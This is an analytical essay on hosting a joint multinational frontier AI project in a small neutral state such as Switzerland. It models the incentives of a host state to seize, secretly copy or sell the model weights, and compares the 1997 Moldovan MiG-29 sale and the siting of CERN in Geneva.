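# Siting a joint frontier AI project in a small neutral state

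## The argument for a small neutral host

A joint frontier AI project is a proposed project in which several governments would develop, fund and oversee a leading-edge AI system. The idea is often called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory in Geneva. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) says the idea was first raised publicly in 2017, by the researcher Gary Marcus at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes the aim as pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project, which might span several sites. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, found no direct precedent for multinational work on frontier AI, so the nearest models are in other fields.

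A joint frontier AI project needs a host state, the country where its machines and staff are located. The host's police and soldiers can easily reach property that belongs to all the members. The host could openly take control of the facility or its contents against the other members' will, which is called seizure. It could also make a covert copy by leaving everything running and secretly copying the AI system, or by knowingly letting someone else do so, and the other members might never find out. One answer is to put the project in a neutral state too small to exploit it alone, following the example of the international bodies that settled in Geneva and Vienna during the Cold War.

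### What the host would hold

The project would bring chips, a power supply, staff and model weights to the host state. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which uses a large part of a developer's machines for months. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

Estimates of the physical scale vary widely. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, extrapolated to a 2030 training run with ten thousand times the computation used for GPT-4. Such a run would take tens of millions of chips of the H100 class (Nvidia's leading AI processor when GPT-4 appeared), 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses, and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading computing cluster would cost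 $3 billion in 2025 and about $21 billion in 2028, and warned that the method behind such figures has significant limitations. Even at $3 billion, the site would be one of the most expensive facilities in a small country.

The staff do not have to live near the machines. In 2024 the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank (now the Centre for Future Generations), proposed a single hub for researchers and one to five separate hubs for computing. It cited the United States, where much of the talent lives in California and many of the data centres are in Arizona. A host could therefore end up with the hardware but few of the people who know how to improve the AI running on it.

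These assets also differ in how they can leave. Buildings and power lines stay where they are, and researchers can fly home. The weights can be copied over a network or onto storage devices that one person can carry, leaving the original in place.

Before construction, the members can make candidate hosts compete, but once they have invested in a site they cannot recover their money, and the host can demand better terms. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, writing about foreign oil and mining companies.

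The investment in a joint AI project would fit his description. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a European project at €30–35 billion over three years, with about €25 billion of that going to data centres. Between 71 and 83 per cent of the early money would therefore be fixed in place. The paper also suggests that host countries might finance their own infrastructure. That would reduce the problem, since the other members would have less to lose and the host would have paid for more of what it might be tempted to take.

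A frontier data centre, however, falls behind without new chips, whereas a mine keeps producing ore after its foreign owners leave. Much of Belfield's wider scheme relies on this dependence, because the few countries that control chip production could refuse the latest generation to any state that breaks the rules. A host that seized a joint project would keep the machines it had but might never receive newer ones. The threat is weaker if the host wants the model weights already in the building.

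### Neutrality and the headquarters agreement

Permanent neutrality is a state's standing commitment to stay out of wars and military alliances. Switzerland and Austria have both declared it. The commitment covers how the state acts towards other states, and does not by itself protect anything that foreigners keep in its territory.

That protection comes from a headquarters agreement, a treaty between an international body and its host that sets the body's privileges and immunities and each side's duties. Its central rule is usually inviolability, which means the host's authorities may not enter or search the body's premises or archives without the body's consent. For a joint AI project, the archives would presumably include the model weights if the drafters said so explicitly.

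Inviolability makes an open seizure a plain breach of treaty, which every other government can see. It protects much less against covert copying, because a rule that restricts the host's police does not deter a spy on the staff. The rule also keeps out police who could help, unless the project invites them in. The members would therefore have to supply much of their own security inside the building, in a country where they command no forces.

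### The premises

None of the proposals for joint AI projects considered below makes the full case for a small neutral host. The case given here is reconstructed from the older precedents and has four premises.

1. The host cannot use the facility alone, because it lacks the experts, the chip supply and the industrial or military base to turn a frontier model into power.
2. It therefore gains little by seizing the facility.
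3. It profits from being trusted as a host, and a seizure would end that profit.
4. Rival powers accept the site because the host belongs to no bloc, so none of them has to put its property in an opponent's hands.

The conclusion is that the members' property is safer in such a state than in a great power, and that governments which would never build in each other's countries could still build together there.

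The argument is most persuasive when a small neutral state is compared with a great power. Few people would worry about Austria seizing a model as they would about a large host, which has the companies, armed forces and engineers to put it to work at once. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, expects that a firm that developed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do most human intellectual work) would be a tempting target for nationalisation in the United States, especially if it earned enormous profits or became central to national security.

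The way Switzerland presents itself offers some evidence for the third premise. In About Switzerland's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence*, the Swiss government ties its role in AI diplomacy to a long tradition of dialogue and mediation, and Geneva is to host the global AI summit of 2027. A state that hosts many summits and secretariats has something to lose by stealing from an organization it hosts. But it is unclear how much it would give up for a large enough prize, and a frontier model would be worth far more than a summit.

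The fourth premise has the most published support, but for projects with less to steal. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger came closest to making the whole argument in *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research* (Diplomatic Courier, June 2019). They proposed an international centre for basic AI research and named Switzerland as a credible host for its "political neutrality, stability, self-reliance" and its experience in bringing different parties together. The centre would attract leading researchers, study the technology's risks, develop norms and train people. Fischer and Wenger did not propose that it train frontier models or claim that being small makes a host safer. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, 2019) urged Switzerland to support a scientific UN panel on AI, which would need offices and experts but no guarded computers. Pascal Kaufmann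 of the Davos laboratory Lab42 went further, telling Swissinfo that Davos and Switzerland would offer a politically neutral place to develop AI itself. He was concerned with who could take part and did not discuss who might steal the result.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. A small state could not assemble a 5-gigawatt cluster and a frontier model by itself, but a joint project would assemble them for it. If the host seized the site, it would have the chips, the electricity and the weights in one place. It would probably lack the researchers, and it would have no assured supply of new hardware, so it would struggle to train the next model. Running the current model would be much easier, and technicians already on the site might manage it unless the members could switch the machines off from abroad.

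### The patron

Even if the first premise holds, the second follows only if the host must use the asset itself to gain by taking it. The host could also gain by passing the weights to a state that can use them.

A patron is a great power that can reward, protect or threaten the host and would gain from having the weights. The seized system's own-use value is what the host could get by running it. Its sale value is what the host could get for it from a patron, in money, protection or access to the patron's technology. Being small lowers the host's own-use value but leaves the sale value, however large or small, largely unchanged. Unlike a particle accelerator, weights are a file that the host could send to a patron, which would already own data centres in which to run the system.

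Writers on AI governance have already treated model weights as something states might bargain with. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists threats that other democracies could use to bring the United States into a joint project. One is to build up their own AI capabilities and then "threaten to sell model weights to China". Those countries would be selling weights they had developed themselves. A host holding other people's weights could offer the same thing at a fraction of the development cost.

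The patron may be able to threaten the host instead of paying it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how other countries could gain access to a leading state's weights by credibly threatening war or threatening to cut off essential components for making chips. If such threats could work against the leading state, a small host would be far less able to resist them. Neutrality makes this worse in one respect, because no ally would be bound to defend the host.

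Secrecy also weakens the third premise, because fear for its reputation restrains a host only from acts that others are likely to discover. An open seizure would end trust in the host within a day, but after making a covert copy it would still host conferences and collect rent. Petropoulos and colleagues would let a joint project expel members for unauthorised technology transfer, though the members would first have to detect the transfer. Expulsion also would not recover the copy, and if the host had made it, the machines would still be on the host's land.

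A neutral state has a reason not to sell to one great power, because doing so would destroy the neutrality that made it worth choosing and make enemies of all the other powers that had trusted it. A government that plans decades ahead might well refuse. This argument is stronger against an open sale than a hidden one, and it offers little reassurance about a host under threat, which may judge that refusing is more dangerous than complying.

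### Where published proposals would put the machines

The main proposals for joint frontier projects put the machines on the territory of large powers or spread them among members.

Belfield would build the project inside the United States. It would join the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies, with American security agencies in charge of physical, cyber and personnel security. He thinks CERN is a poor model because its physics had no significant dual-use (both civilian and military) implications, whereas frontier AI does, and because the risk of espionage and model theft is very high. The F-35 fighter programme, which Washington leads and its allies help fund, is closer to what he has in mind. His siting considerations include cheap and reliable electricity, available land, stable geology and a nearby international city, which helps scientific collaboration.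 He gives Geneva as an example of such a city, but neutrality is not among his considerations.

In its January 2026 note, Forethought proposes putting half the computing capacity in the United States and the rest on the territory of other founding members. The suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip production. None is permanently neutral. The large American share is meant to make the plan acceptable in Washington. Two measures are meant to protect the other founders if the United States tries to take everything once AGI exists. First, the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. Second, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement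 of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. A government that seized every data centre on its own soil would still need the consent of five others, and a patron that bought one founder's part could not run the model with it.

This partly answers the patron objection, whether or not the host is small or neutral. But it leaves a gap, because a model has to be in readable form inside the chips that run it, and those chips are on some country's territory. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible" and describes its note as work in progress. Abecassis and colleagues warn against relying on foreign computing providers because those providers have physical access to the equipment. They allow that better hardware security might one day make that access much harder to exploit.

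Bostrom's scheme is built on private companies with shareholders around the world, so it is not a joint project in the sense used here, but it has the same host, the United States. The host government could block the development or sale of particular products and insist on measures against espionage. In the fully developed version, it would also promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force out foreign shareholders. To back up the promise, Bostrom would place a significant portion of the data centres in several countries, as far as security permits. If the United States broke its promise, other governments could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their territory. The scheme would thus let hosts deter one another with the same power to seize that the argument for a neutral host treats as the danger.

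Belfield argues that a cluster spread over many sites would be less efficient, harder to keep secure and harder to monitor for secret training runs. He cites an experiment in which a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained 1.7 to 2.3 times more slowly in a distributed arrangement. That was a small model and the test dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence for the exact size of the penalty. Abecassis and colleagues expect concentration to give only marginal performance advantages. The security point is harder to dismiss. Spreading the machines protects the members against seizure, but every site that holds readable weights is another place from which someone can copy them.

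The plans that leave out American leadership do not propose a neutral host either. Abecassis and colleagues write for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources that cannot stay at the frontier alone. They favour a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, and name no host. They also want the partnership to minimise its use of computing in non-member states, so a neutral country that did not join would be a poor choice by their standard. The International Center for Future Generations wants its research hub to have good transport links, existing talent and a metropolitan setting that suits foreign staff. Its computing hubs need space, steady clean power such as hydroelectric or nuclear, fast internet connections and good logistics. A small neutral state could meet all of these criteria, but so could a larger, non-neutral country such as France.

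The think tank's later plan, by Petropoulos and colleagues, does name Switzerland, along with Britain and Canada, as a natural founding member from outside the European Union, because of its central location and its research. Switzerland would join as one of a group of trusted partners in a project meant to strengthen European security and competitiveness. The European Commission has been less encouraging. A spokeswoman told Swissinfo that its own "CERN for AI" initiative would normally be for EU countries, and that the reference to CERN was symbolic.

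These projects consist mainly of friendly states, which have less need of neutral ground, and this explains much of the silence about neutrality. Belfield rules out a joint project between the United States and China as neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought would encourage China to join later but not to found the project. The fourth premise matters most in the kind of project that Belfield rejects, one that includes rivals from the start. In an alliance of like-minded states, the case for a small host has to rest on the first three premises, and the patron would be an outsider with strong reasons to approach the host.

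## What a host gains by seizing, using or selling

A simple model illustrates how much difference a buyer makes to a small host. Its numbers are made up and in arbitrary units, because nobody has measured what a government would pay for a frontier model or what a reputation as a trustworthy host is worth.

### The host's calculation

Four quantities describe the host's choice:

- U is the host's own-use value.
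- S is its sale value.
- V is the future benefit of remaining the host, including rent, jobs, prestige and access to the project's results.
- C is the expected cost of penalties from the other members, such as trade sanctions or an end to chip deliveries.

The host seizes the facility if max(U, S) > V + C, that is, if the value of using it (U) or selling it (S), whichever is greater, exceeds everything the host would lose (V + C).

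The sale value is S = bB, where B is the buyer's gain from having the weights and b is the share of that gain the buyer gives the host. The host's small size lowers U but not B, which depends on the buyer's engineers, companies and soldiers.

Suppose U is 5 and V + C is 30. Without a buyer, the host compares a gain of 5 with a loss of 30 and leaves the facility alone. Now suppose a patron would gain 400 from the weights and offers the host a tenth of that. S is then 40, which is more than 30, so the host sells, even though it is as small and neutral as before.

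The host needs only 7.5 per cent of the buyer's gain to break even. It would refuse a patron that offered 5 per cent, worth 20, but the patron could raise its offer and still keep most of the benefit. Some price suits both sides whenever B is larger than V + C, so the members cannot count on a low offer to protect them. Distrust between the host and the patron protects the members better. Once the patron has the weights, the host cannot make it pay, and a promise of protection ten years from now is worth less than cash.

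V can also change. It would fall if the host expected the project to close soon, or the members to move the machines elsewhere, because the host would then have less to lose by betraying them. The members could raise V by paying more rent. In the example, an extra payment worth slightly more than 10 would make the host prefer to keep its word.

That possibility gives the host a reason to talk about selling even if it never intends to sell. In Forethought's note, the purpose of threatening to sell weights to China is to win concessions from Washington. The note suggests that such threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little by agreeing to a joint project. It also concedes that many of its threats are far outside what anyone would expect today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed a rival was about to develop AGI.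 The note is evidence that people who plan such projects regard a sale as a plausible move, though no state has yet tried one.

### Copying in secret

A host that secretly copies the weights loses V and incurs C only if the other members find out. If the probability of detection is d, the expected loss falls from V + C to d(V + C). With d at 0.3, the expected loss in the example is 9.

A host without a buyer would still abstain, because its gain of 5 is less than its expected loss of 9. It would be tempted only if the chance of detection fell below one in six. A host with a buyer would gain 40 against the same expected loss of 9. Better detection alone would not deter it, since it would lose only 30 even if detection were certain. The members would have to raise both the penalties and the chance of detection. Doubling V + C to 60 and raising d to 0.7 would be just enough, making the expected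 loss 42 against a gain of 40.

Extra rent is a poor way to deter secret copying, because the host weighs the loss of that rent by how likely it thinks it is to be caught. At a detection rate of 0.3, the members would have to raise V + C from 30 to more than 133 to outweigh a sale worth 40.

The figure of 0.3 is a guess, and there is little public evidence with which to improve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which may mean that none had occurred or that thefts had gone unnoticed. It also cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked five American AI companies for data on every known attempt to access their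 weights, as Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. If he had to ask for this data, the members of a joint project could hardly be confident in their own estimate of d.

A host has advantages over a foreign hacker because it controls the cables, the power supply and the border, and decides which foreigners may live near the site. But it would be an obvious suspect if the weights turned up abroad, which should make it more cautious. The host's risk is the chance that the members both discover that the weights were copied and blame the host for it. If a patron bribed a technician and the local security service deliberately ignored it, the members might learn that the weights had leaked but be unable to show that the government had allowed it.

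### When the patron threatens

Besides offering a reward, the patron could threaten to impose a loss, T, if the host refuses. The host then hands over a secret copy if S + T > d(V + C).

Suppose the patron offers 1 per cent of its gain, so that S is 4. Without a threat, the host would refuse, because it expects to lose 9 by copying. Adding a threat worth 6 brings the total to 10, and the host complies. To get an open handover with the same offer, the patron would need a threat worth more than 26. The secret route therefore demands less of both the patron and the host.

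T is large for a host that buys its energy from the patron, exports to it or fears its army. The members can respond by offering the host protection, which lowers T, or by threatening worse punishment for giving in, which raises C. Threatening punishment leaves a weak government facing threats from both sides, and it may side with whichever can hurt it more.

### Moldova's fighter aircraft

Moldova, a small, poor country between Romania and Ukraine, faced a choice of this kind in 1997. It had acquired a squadron of MiG-29 fighter jets when the Soviet Union collapsed. Wayne Merry, the Pentagon official who conducted the first negotiations to buy them, later wrote in a commentary for the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the jets were of no practical use to Moldova. The government could not afford fuel for training, and the country barely had enough airspace for the planes to turn around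 in, so U in the model was close to zero.

The United States bought 21 MiG-29s from Moldova under an agreement of 10 October 1997. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Buys Moldovan Aircraft to Prevent Acquisition by Iran* and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Buys 21 MIGs From Moldova* (1997) give the same breakdown: 14 MiG-29Cs, six MiG-29As and one MiG-29B. American officials described the MiG-29Cs as capable of carrying nuclear weapons. The purchase also included about 500 air-to-air missiles.

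The two governments agreed to keep the price secret, but Moldova's finance minister told reporters that the budget would gain $40 million. RFE/RL (1997) also reported a Moldovan parliamentarian's figure of $80 million, half of it in goods. Both figures could be right, since the package included aid and military surplus as well as cash. The cash came to about $1.9 million per aircraft, while comparable new planes cost $20–25 million.

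Iran's interest in the aircraft is well documented. According to the Arms Control Association, Moldova told Washington in late 1996 that Iran had enquired about the planes, and later that Iranians had inspected them. It is much less clear whether Iran made a firm bid. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moldovan Ex-Defense Minister’s Trial Boomerangs* reports an Iranian offer of $95 million. Merry wrote in The Washington Times (2006) that an arms dealer had mentioned the figure on behalf of an unnamed client, but that nobody ever produced the money. Europa Liberă Moldova reported that Petru Lucinschi, Moldova's president at the time of the sale, testified in court that South Korea had offered $93 million, but that the Americans had warned him the planes would end up in Iran and that Moldova had to accept Washington's lower bid.

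Both men had reasons to defend the deal. Merry had helped negotiate it, and Lucinschi was testifying at the trial of his former defence minister, Valeriu Pasat. Prosecutors accused Pasat of costing the state $55 million, the difference between the American payment and the supposed Iranian offer. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in January 2006, but an appeals court cleared him of blame for the sale, according to The Week's *Cheap jets to U.S.*

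Merry's account also explains why Moldova might have refused the higher bid even if it was real. If the planes had gone to Iran, American law would have required Washington to end its aid to Moldova, and Merry had no doubt that Washington would also have used its influence in international financial institutions to punish Moldova as an example to others. If those penalties cost Moldova more than $55 million, the American offer of $40 million was better. Moldova's losses would probably have reached that figure quickly, since its government could not even pay for jet fuel.

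The sale supports two parts of the model. Moldova sold an asset it could not use, and a great power bought it for less than the reported rival bid, with a threat in the background. But Moldova was selling its own property, betrayed no partners and gave up no hosting income, so the case cannot show how much a state would sacrifice to keep a promise.

Weights would also be harder to take off the market. The Pentagon bought the aircraft largely to keep them away from Iran, and American crews flew them to Ohio. If the members of a joint project paid a host for its copy of the weights, the host could keep another copy and sell it to their rival. The host might also sell copies to several patrons, though each sale would make the weights less exclusive and probably cheaper.

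The purchase is encouraging for the members in one respect, because Russia would supply spare parts only for MiGs sold with its consent, and a buyer of stolen weights would likewise still need chips and updates that the members could withhold.

### Small hosts and great powers

A great power could use the same facility itself, without finding a buyer. If that use were worth 200 to it and it also stood to lose 30, it would seize the site at once. The table gives the level that V + C must exceed to deter each kind of host.

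| Host | Best available gain | V + C needed against open seizure | V + C needed against secret copying (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small state without a buyer | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Small state with a buyer | 40 | 40 | 133 |
| Great power | 200 | 200 | 667 |

The small state with a buyer needs only a fifth as much deterrence as the great power. The members could also supply it more easily, because sanctions that would badly damage Austria would do little harm to the United States. On these numbers the small host is safer but still not safe, because it sells when V + C is 30.

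The comparison changes if the danger is that a patron threatens the host. Few states could frighten a great power into handing over the weights, and its counter-intelligence services would probably keep foreign spies out better than a small state's. A great power might also have a near-equal model of its own, which would bring U well below 200.

Who would end up with the weights also depends on the host. If Washington seized a joint project on American soil, the other members would lose their investment to an ally that already had access to the system. If a small host sold the weights, the buyer could be the country the project was meant to stay ahead of. An alliance that feared China more than it feared Washington might reasonably accept a higher risk of seizure in the United States to avoid a lower risk of sale in Switzerland, but members that most feared American dominance would not.

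### Who would want to buy

The result depends heavily on B, and the largest claims about B are warnings rather than measurements. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Khanna wrote that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click.

Recent comparisons of Chinese and American models suggest that a host would gain less. In late 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggested that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricted access to chips and American companies made their models harder to imitate. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with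 US rivals to just 3%* reported an October comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence that was more favorable to China. On LiveBench, a set of tests for language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model.

The estimate in months is more useful here because a thief mainly gains time, and because models a few points apart on one test may differ greatly on harder work. If the gap is nine months, a stolen copy of the best public model would save a Chinese developer about nine months. The copy would be valuable, but it would lose much of that value within the year.

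A successful joint project could make the gap much wider. Forethought's plan would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, while members stopped training frontier models elsewhere. The resulting system might have no near equal. B would rise with the system's lead, so the members would have the most reason to fear their host when the project was going best.

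A buyer may also be able to get part of a model's value without its weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models this way, a charge that Beijing rejects. If the committee is right, distillation lowers what a Chinese buyer would pay for weights, and the new defences against distillation raise it again. A joint project that kept its model off the public market would rule out distillation, which would make the weights worth more to a patron because there would be no other way to get the model's capabilities.

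A buyer also needs chips to run a stolen model, and a shortage limits how many copies it can run and so how much work they can do. China's access to advanced processors has tightened, although DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. A shortage would lower B, but probably not to zero, since even a few copies could help the buyer's engineers train a model of their own.

A member of the project would gain least, because it can already use the system. It might still want a private copy to escape the project's rules. Developers often build a model's safeguards into its weights, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that anyone who holds the weights could remove those safeguards.

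The likely buyer therefore depends on who has been left out of the project. If the United States and its allies built it without China, China would be the obvious buyer, because it has the engineers and enough chips to make B large. If middle powers built it without the United States or China, both could approach the host. The United States would have little reason to pay for a system weaker than its own, though it might want to know what its allies had built. China's interest would depend on whether the project had overtaken Chinese developers.

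If both great powers belonged, the remaining outsiders would have fewer chips and less to gain. Suppose their gain, B, fell from 400 to 60. An offer of a tenth of that would be worth 6 to the host, less than its expected loss of 9 from secret copying, so it would refuse. An offer of a fifth, worth 12, would tempt it again, so even this arrangement needs good detection. A neutral host is therefore safest in a project that includes both rivals, but that is also the hardest kind to negotiate.

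If several states each held part of the encrypted weights, the host would have no complete copy to sell except while the model was running unencrypted on its territory.

### A pledge never to buy

The members could try to leave the host without buyers by promising never to buy, accept or use weights taken from the project. A member that broke this promise would clearly breach the treaty, and could not excuse itself by blaming the host.

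The pledge would bind the states with the least reason to buy, since they already have access, but not an excluded great power. Forethought's draft treaty offers one way to reach outsiders. Countries that stop training frontier models, and refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members, would be in "good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted use of the AI and the right to trade in AI products. Members would shut countries not in good standing out of AI-related trade. The draft does not mention buying stolen weights, but a condition against it would be easy to add. An outsider with much to lose from exclusion would then gain less by buying them.

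Someone would still have to detect that a buyer was running the stolen model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how governments could check one another's compliance when well-resourced states try to cheat. They warn that secret data centres may be difficult to detect, and would rather track AI chips, which come from few suppliers. But tracking chips would not reveal a buyer that ran the stolen model in an ordinary, declared data centre. To catch that, inspectors would have to know about every model running there, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult.

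Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about whistleblowers and interviews. Buying weights would involve negotiators, engineers and somebody to authorise the payment, and any of them might talk, although doing so is much riskier in some countries than in others. They also suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and monitoring that centre closely. In a joint project, the members could watch the host's site, where they have a right to be, instead of searching for a copy of the weights after it has left.

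The dispute over distillation gives some idea of what would follow an accusation. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation. The Treasury secretary threatened sanctions, and China rejected the charge. The accusers had unusually good evidence because the copying passed through the victims' servers. Anthropic claimed to have counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A state that bought stolen weights and ran them on its own machines would leave no such records, so it could deny the purchase more convincingly.

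The project's rules could make it impossible to punish a powerful member. Forethought's draft requires two-thirds of the votes to enforce the agreement and gives the United States 52 per cent, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. A neutral arbitrator could rule on a breach, but the members would still have to carry out the punishment.

The penalty would also have to be very large. In the worked example, a buyer gains 400 and the host needs only 9 to make a secret copy worthwhile, so the members would have to impose an expected penalty of more than 391 on the buyer to leave no price that suits both. If they detected three purchases in ten, the penalty for each detected purchase would have to be about 1,300, more than three times what the weights were worth to the buyer. For a middle-sized power that gained only 60, the penalty would have to be about 170, which members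 acting together might be able to impose by restricting trade and chip supplies.

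## CERN in Geneva and the rocket programme the neutrals refused

Twelve European governments set up CERN near Geneva in the early 1950s to build particle accelerators that none of them would pay for alone. It is the best-known joint scientific project in a small neutral state, but a poor match for a store of model weights. CERN publishes its findings, so a host that took it over would have had almost nothing to sell. The Swiss government took part only on the condition that CERN publish its results. Ten years later Switzerland, Sweden and Austria stayed out of a European rocket programme because it was too close to military work.

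### Four bids for one laboratory

UNESCO brought European governments together in December 1951 to discuss a shared laboratory. Two months later eleven of them agreed to create a planning council. According to CERN's *Early beginnings*, the council first met in May 1952 and asked any government that wanted to host the laboratory to bid before the end of July. Switzerland offered Geneva, Denmark Copenhagen, the Netherlands Arnhem, and France Longjumeau, near Paris.

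The physicist Lew Kowarski directed the group that planned CERN's site and buildings. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), he recalled that the group compared the four candidate sites using local authorities' answers to the same questionnaire. Some experts wanted to build on an existing national centre, above all Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. The planners preferred a new site outside any national laboratory, partly to stress that the project was multinational.

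*CERN* (2024), by the Dutch particle physics institute Nikhef, describes the contest to host the laboratory, drawing on the laboratory's official history. It says the list of criteria seemed tailor-made for Geneva. But when the delegates met in Amsterdam in early October 1952, they agreed after a day of presentations that all four sites met the technical requirements, so the choice had to be made on political grounds.

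Copenhagen dropped out first. Delegates thought it remote, cold and too much Bohr's domain, and the British, who had sided with him, decided that it was too close to Russia. Denmark withdrew on condition that Copenhagen became a centre for theory, and the council kept CERN's theoretical work there, expecting it to stay for three years. France dropped out next, mainly because many countries preferred a "smaller and less dominant country" as host.

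France and Italy then backed Geneva, while Britain, Germany and the northern countries wanted Arnhem, which was closer to them and had physicists they knew well. The Dutch delegate, Jan Hendrik Bannier, said thirty years later that the French would have walked out if the dispute had continued, and that insisting on Arnhem might have endangered the whole project. The Netherlands gave way, and the meeting chose Geneva unanimously.

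CERN's *Where to build?* gives three reasons for choosing Geneva: its central location, Swiss neutrality during the war, and the international organisations already there. Genève internationale's *CERN* adds that France was quite content with a French-speaking city.

No one in these accounts argues that Switzerland was too small to exploit the laboratory. The objection to France comes closest, but it seems to have been about how much influence a large country would have over a shared institution on its soil. Denmark and the Netherlands were also small, so size gave Switzerland no advantage over them. Switzerland was neutral and they were both in NATO, but Britain and Germany still preferred Arnhem. France's threat to leave may have mattered as much as anything about the host country.

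Neutrality mattered more to the physicists. Strasser (2009), in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe*, used the Swiss government's files on the project to show that in 1951 Swiss physicists hoped a site in a country with a "neutrality tradition" would help keep the laboratory out of military and political hands. Pierre Auger, the French physicist who led the planning at UNESCO, was eager for Switzerland to take part. Strasser thinks Auger probably saw Swiss membership as the best public guarantee that no large state's generals were running the project. In both arguments the neutral host is a check on the powerful members, but neither includes a check on the host.

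### The Swiss conditions

In August 1951, UNESCO invited Switzerland to the December conference, and the foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, asked the country's physicists for advice. Most of them were in favour. The laboratory would give them research opportunities that Switzerland could not provide alone, and some pointed out that Swiss companies might earn more from selling it equipment than the government paid in contributions. According to Genève internationale, the government promised 4.5 million of the 120 million francs needed for equipment and buildings, and then 300,000 francs a year.

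A few physicists worried that the large members would want military research, and that the secrecy this required would stop them from sharing results. They had good reason to worry, because several European countries, including Switzerland, were trying to develop atomic bombs. Strasser notes that the Swiss government objected to military research only when it was done jointly with other countries, since that would violate neutrality. A small neutral state could therefore have used a nuclear laboratory for its own purposes, if the laboratory had contained the right equipment. This counts against the premise that such a host cannot exploit what it holds.

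The government told its delegates to propose Geneva, with one non-negotiable condition in three parts. The organisation had to be open to all European nations, including those of Eastern Europe. Its activities "cannot be secret in any way". It could pursue only scientific and civilian goals.

Albert Picot, a Geneva politician in the delegation, wanted the talks to continue under UNESCO, while France preferred a separate group of governments. Picot argued that Eastern European countries could still join through UNESCO and that, because UNESCO was a "glass house", nobody could suspect it of hiding military secrets. Swiss officials later used the same phrase for CERN. To reassure parliament, Picot pointed out that governments build atomic bombs in extremely secret places, and CERN would not be one.

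Openness thus served the purpose that inspections might serve elsewhere. The Swiss government could not easily have proved to Moscow, or to its own voters, that a closed laboratory was doing no weapons research. If the laboratory published everything and let foreign scientists work there, outsiders could judge for themselves.

The demand to admit Eastern Europe caused the most trouble. French and Italian delegates said privately that they wanted only Western members, because communist countries would gain valuable information and give none in return. Britain, which wanted to admit the Commonwealth and the United States, persuaded the others to remove the word "European" from the description of possible members. Only Switzerland voted against the change. Petitpierre feared that CERN would become "a new organization of the Western bloc" and was ready to give up hosting it if that happened.

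The solution was to let any country, whether Poland or the United States, apply for membership but give every existing member a veto. The historian John Krige, whom Strasser quotes, wrote that this "preserved the appearance of openness while masking the reality of exclusivity". Switzerland accepted this arrangement. Its government had reluctantly signed an export-control agreement with Washington in 1951 and wanted to show that it was still independent.

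The arrangement did not bring in the Soviet Union. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, by Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, reports that CERN rejected an informal Soviet approach in 1955, probably because it had suspended new admissions for at least two years. That November Boris Vannikov, a Soviet deputy minister responsible for atomic weapons and energy, proposed a rival institute for the Eastern bloc. He warned that paying for CERN's facilities would not guarantee access to them if there were "possible complications". Hof and colleagues take him to mean that Switzerland might not stay neutral. The new institute opened at Dubna, in the Soviet Union, in 1956.

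CERN is therefore weak evidence that rival powers will trust their property to a neutral host. The Soviet Union never had property at stake there, and at least one of its senior officials had doubts about Switzerland. CERN was more successful as a meeting place, where Soviet and American physicists worked during the Cold War, although it has excluded Russia and Belarus from its collaborations since 2022.

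### A machine with little to steal

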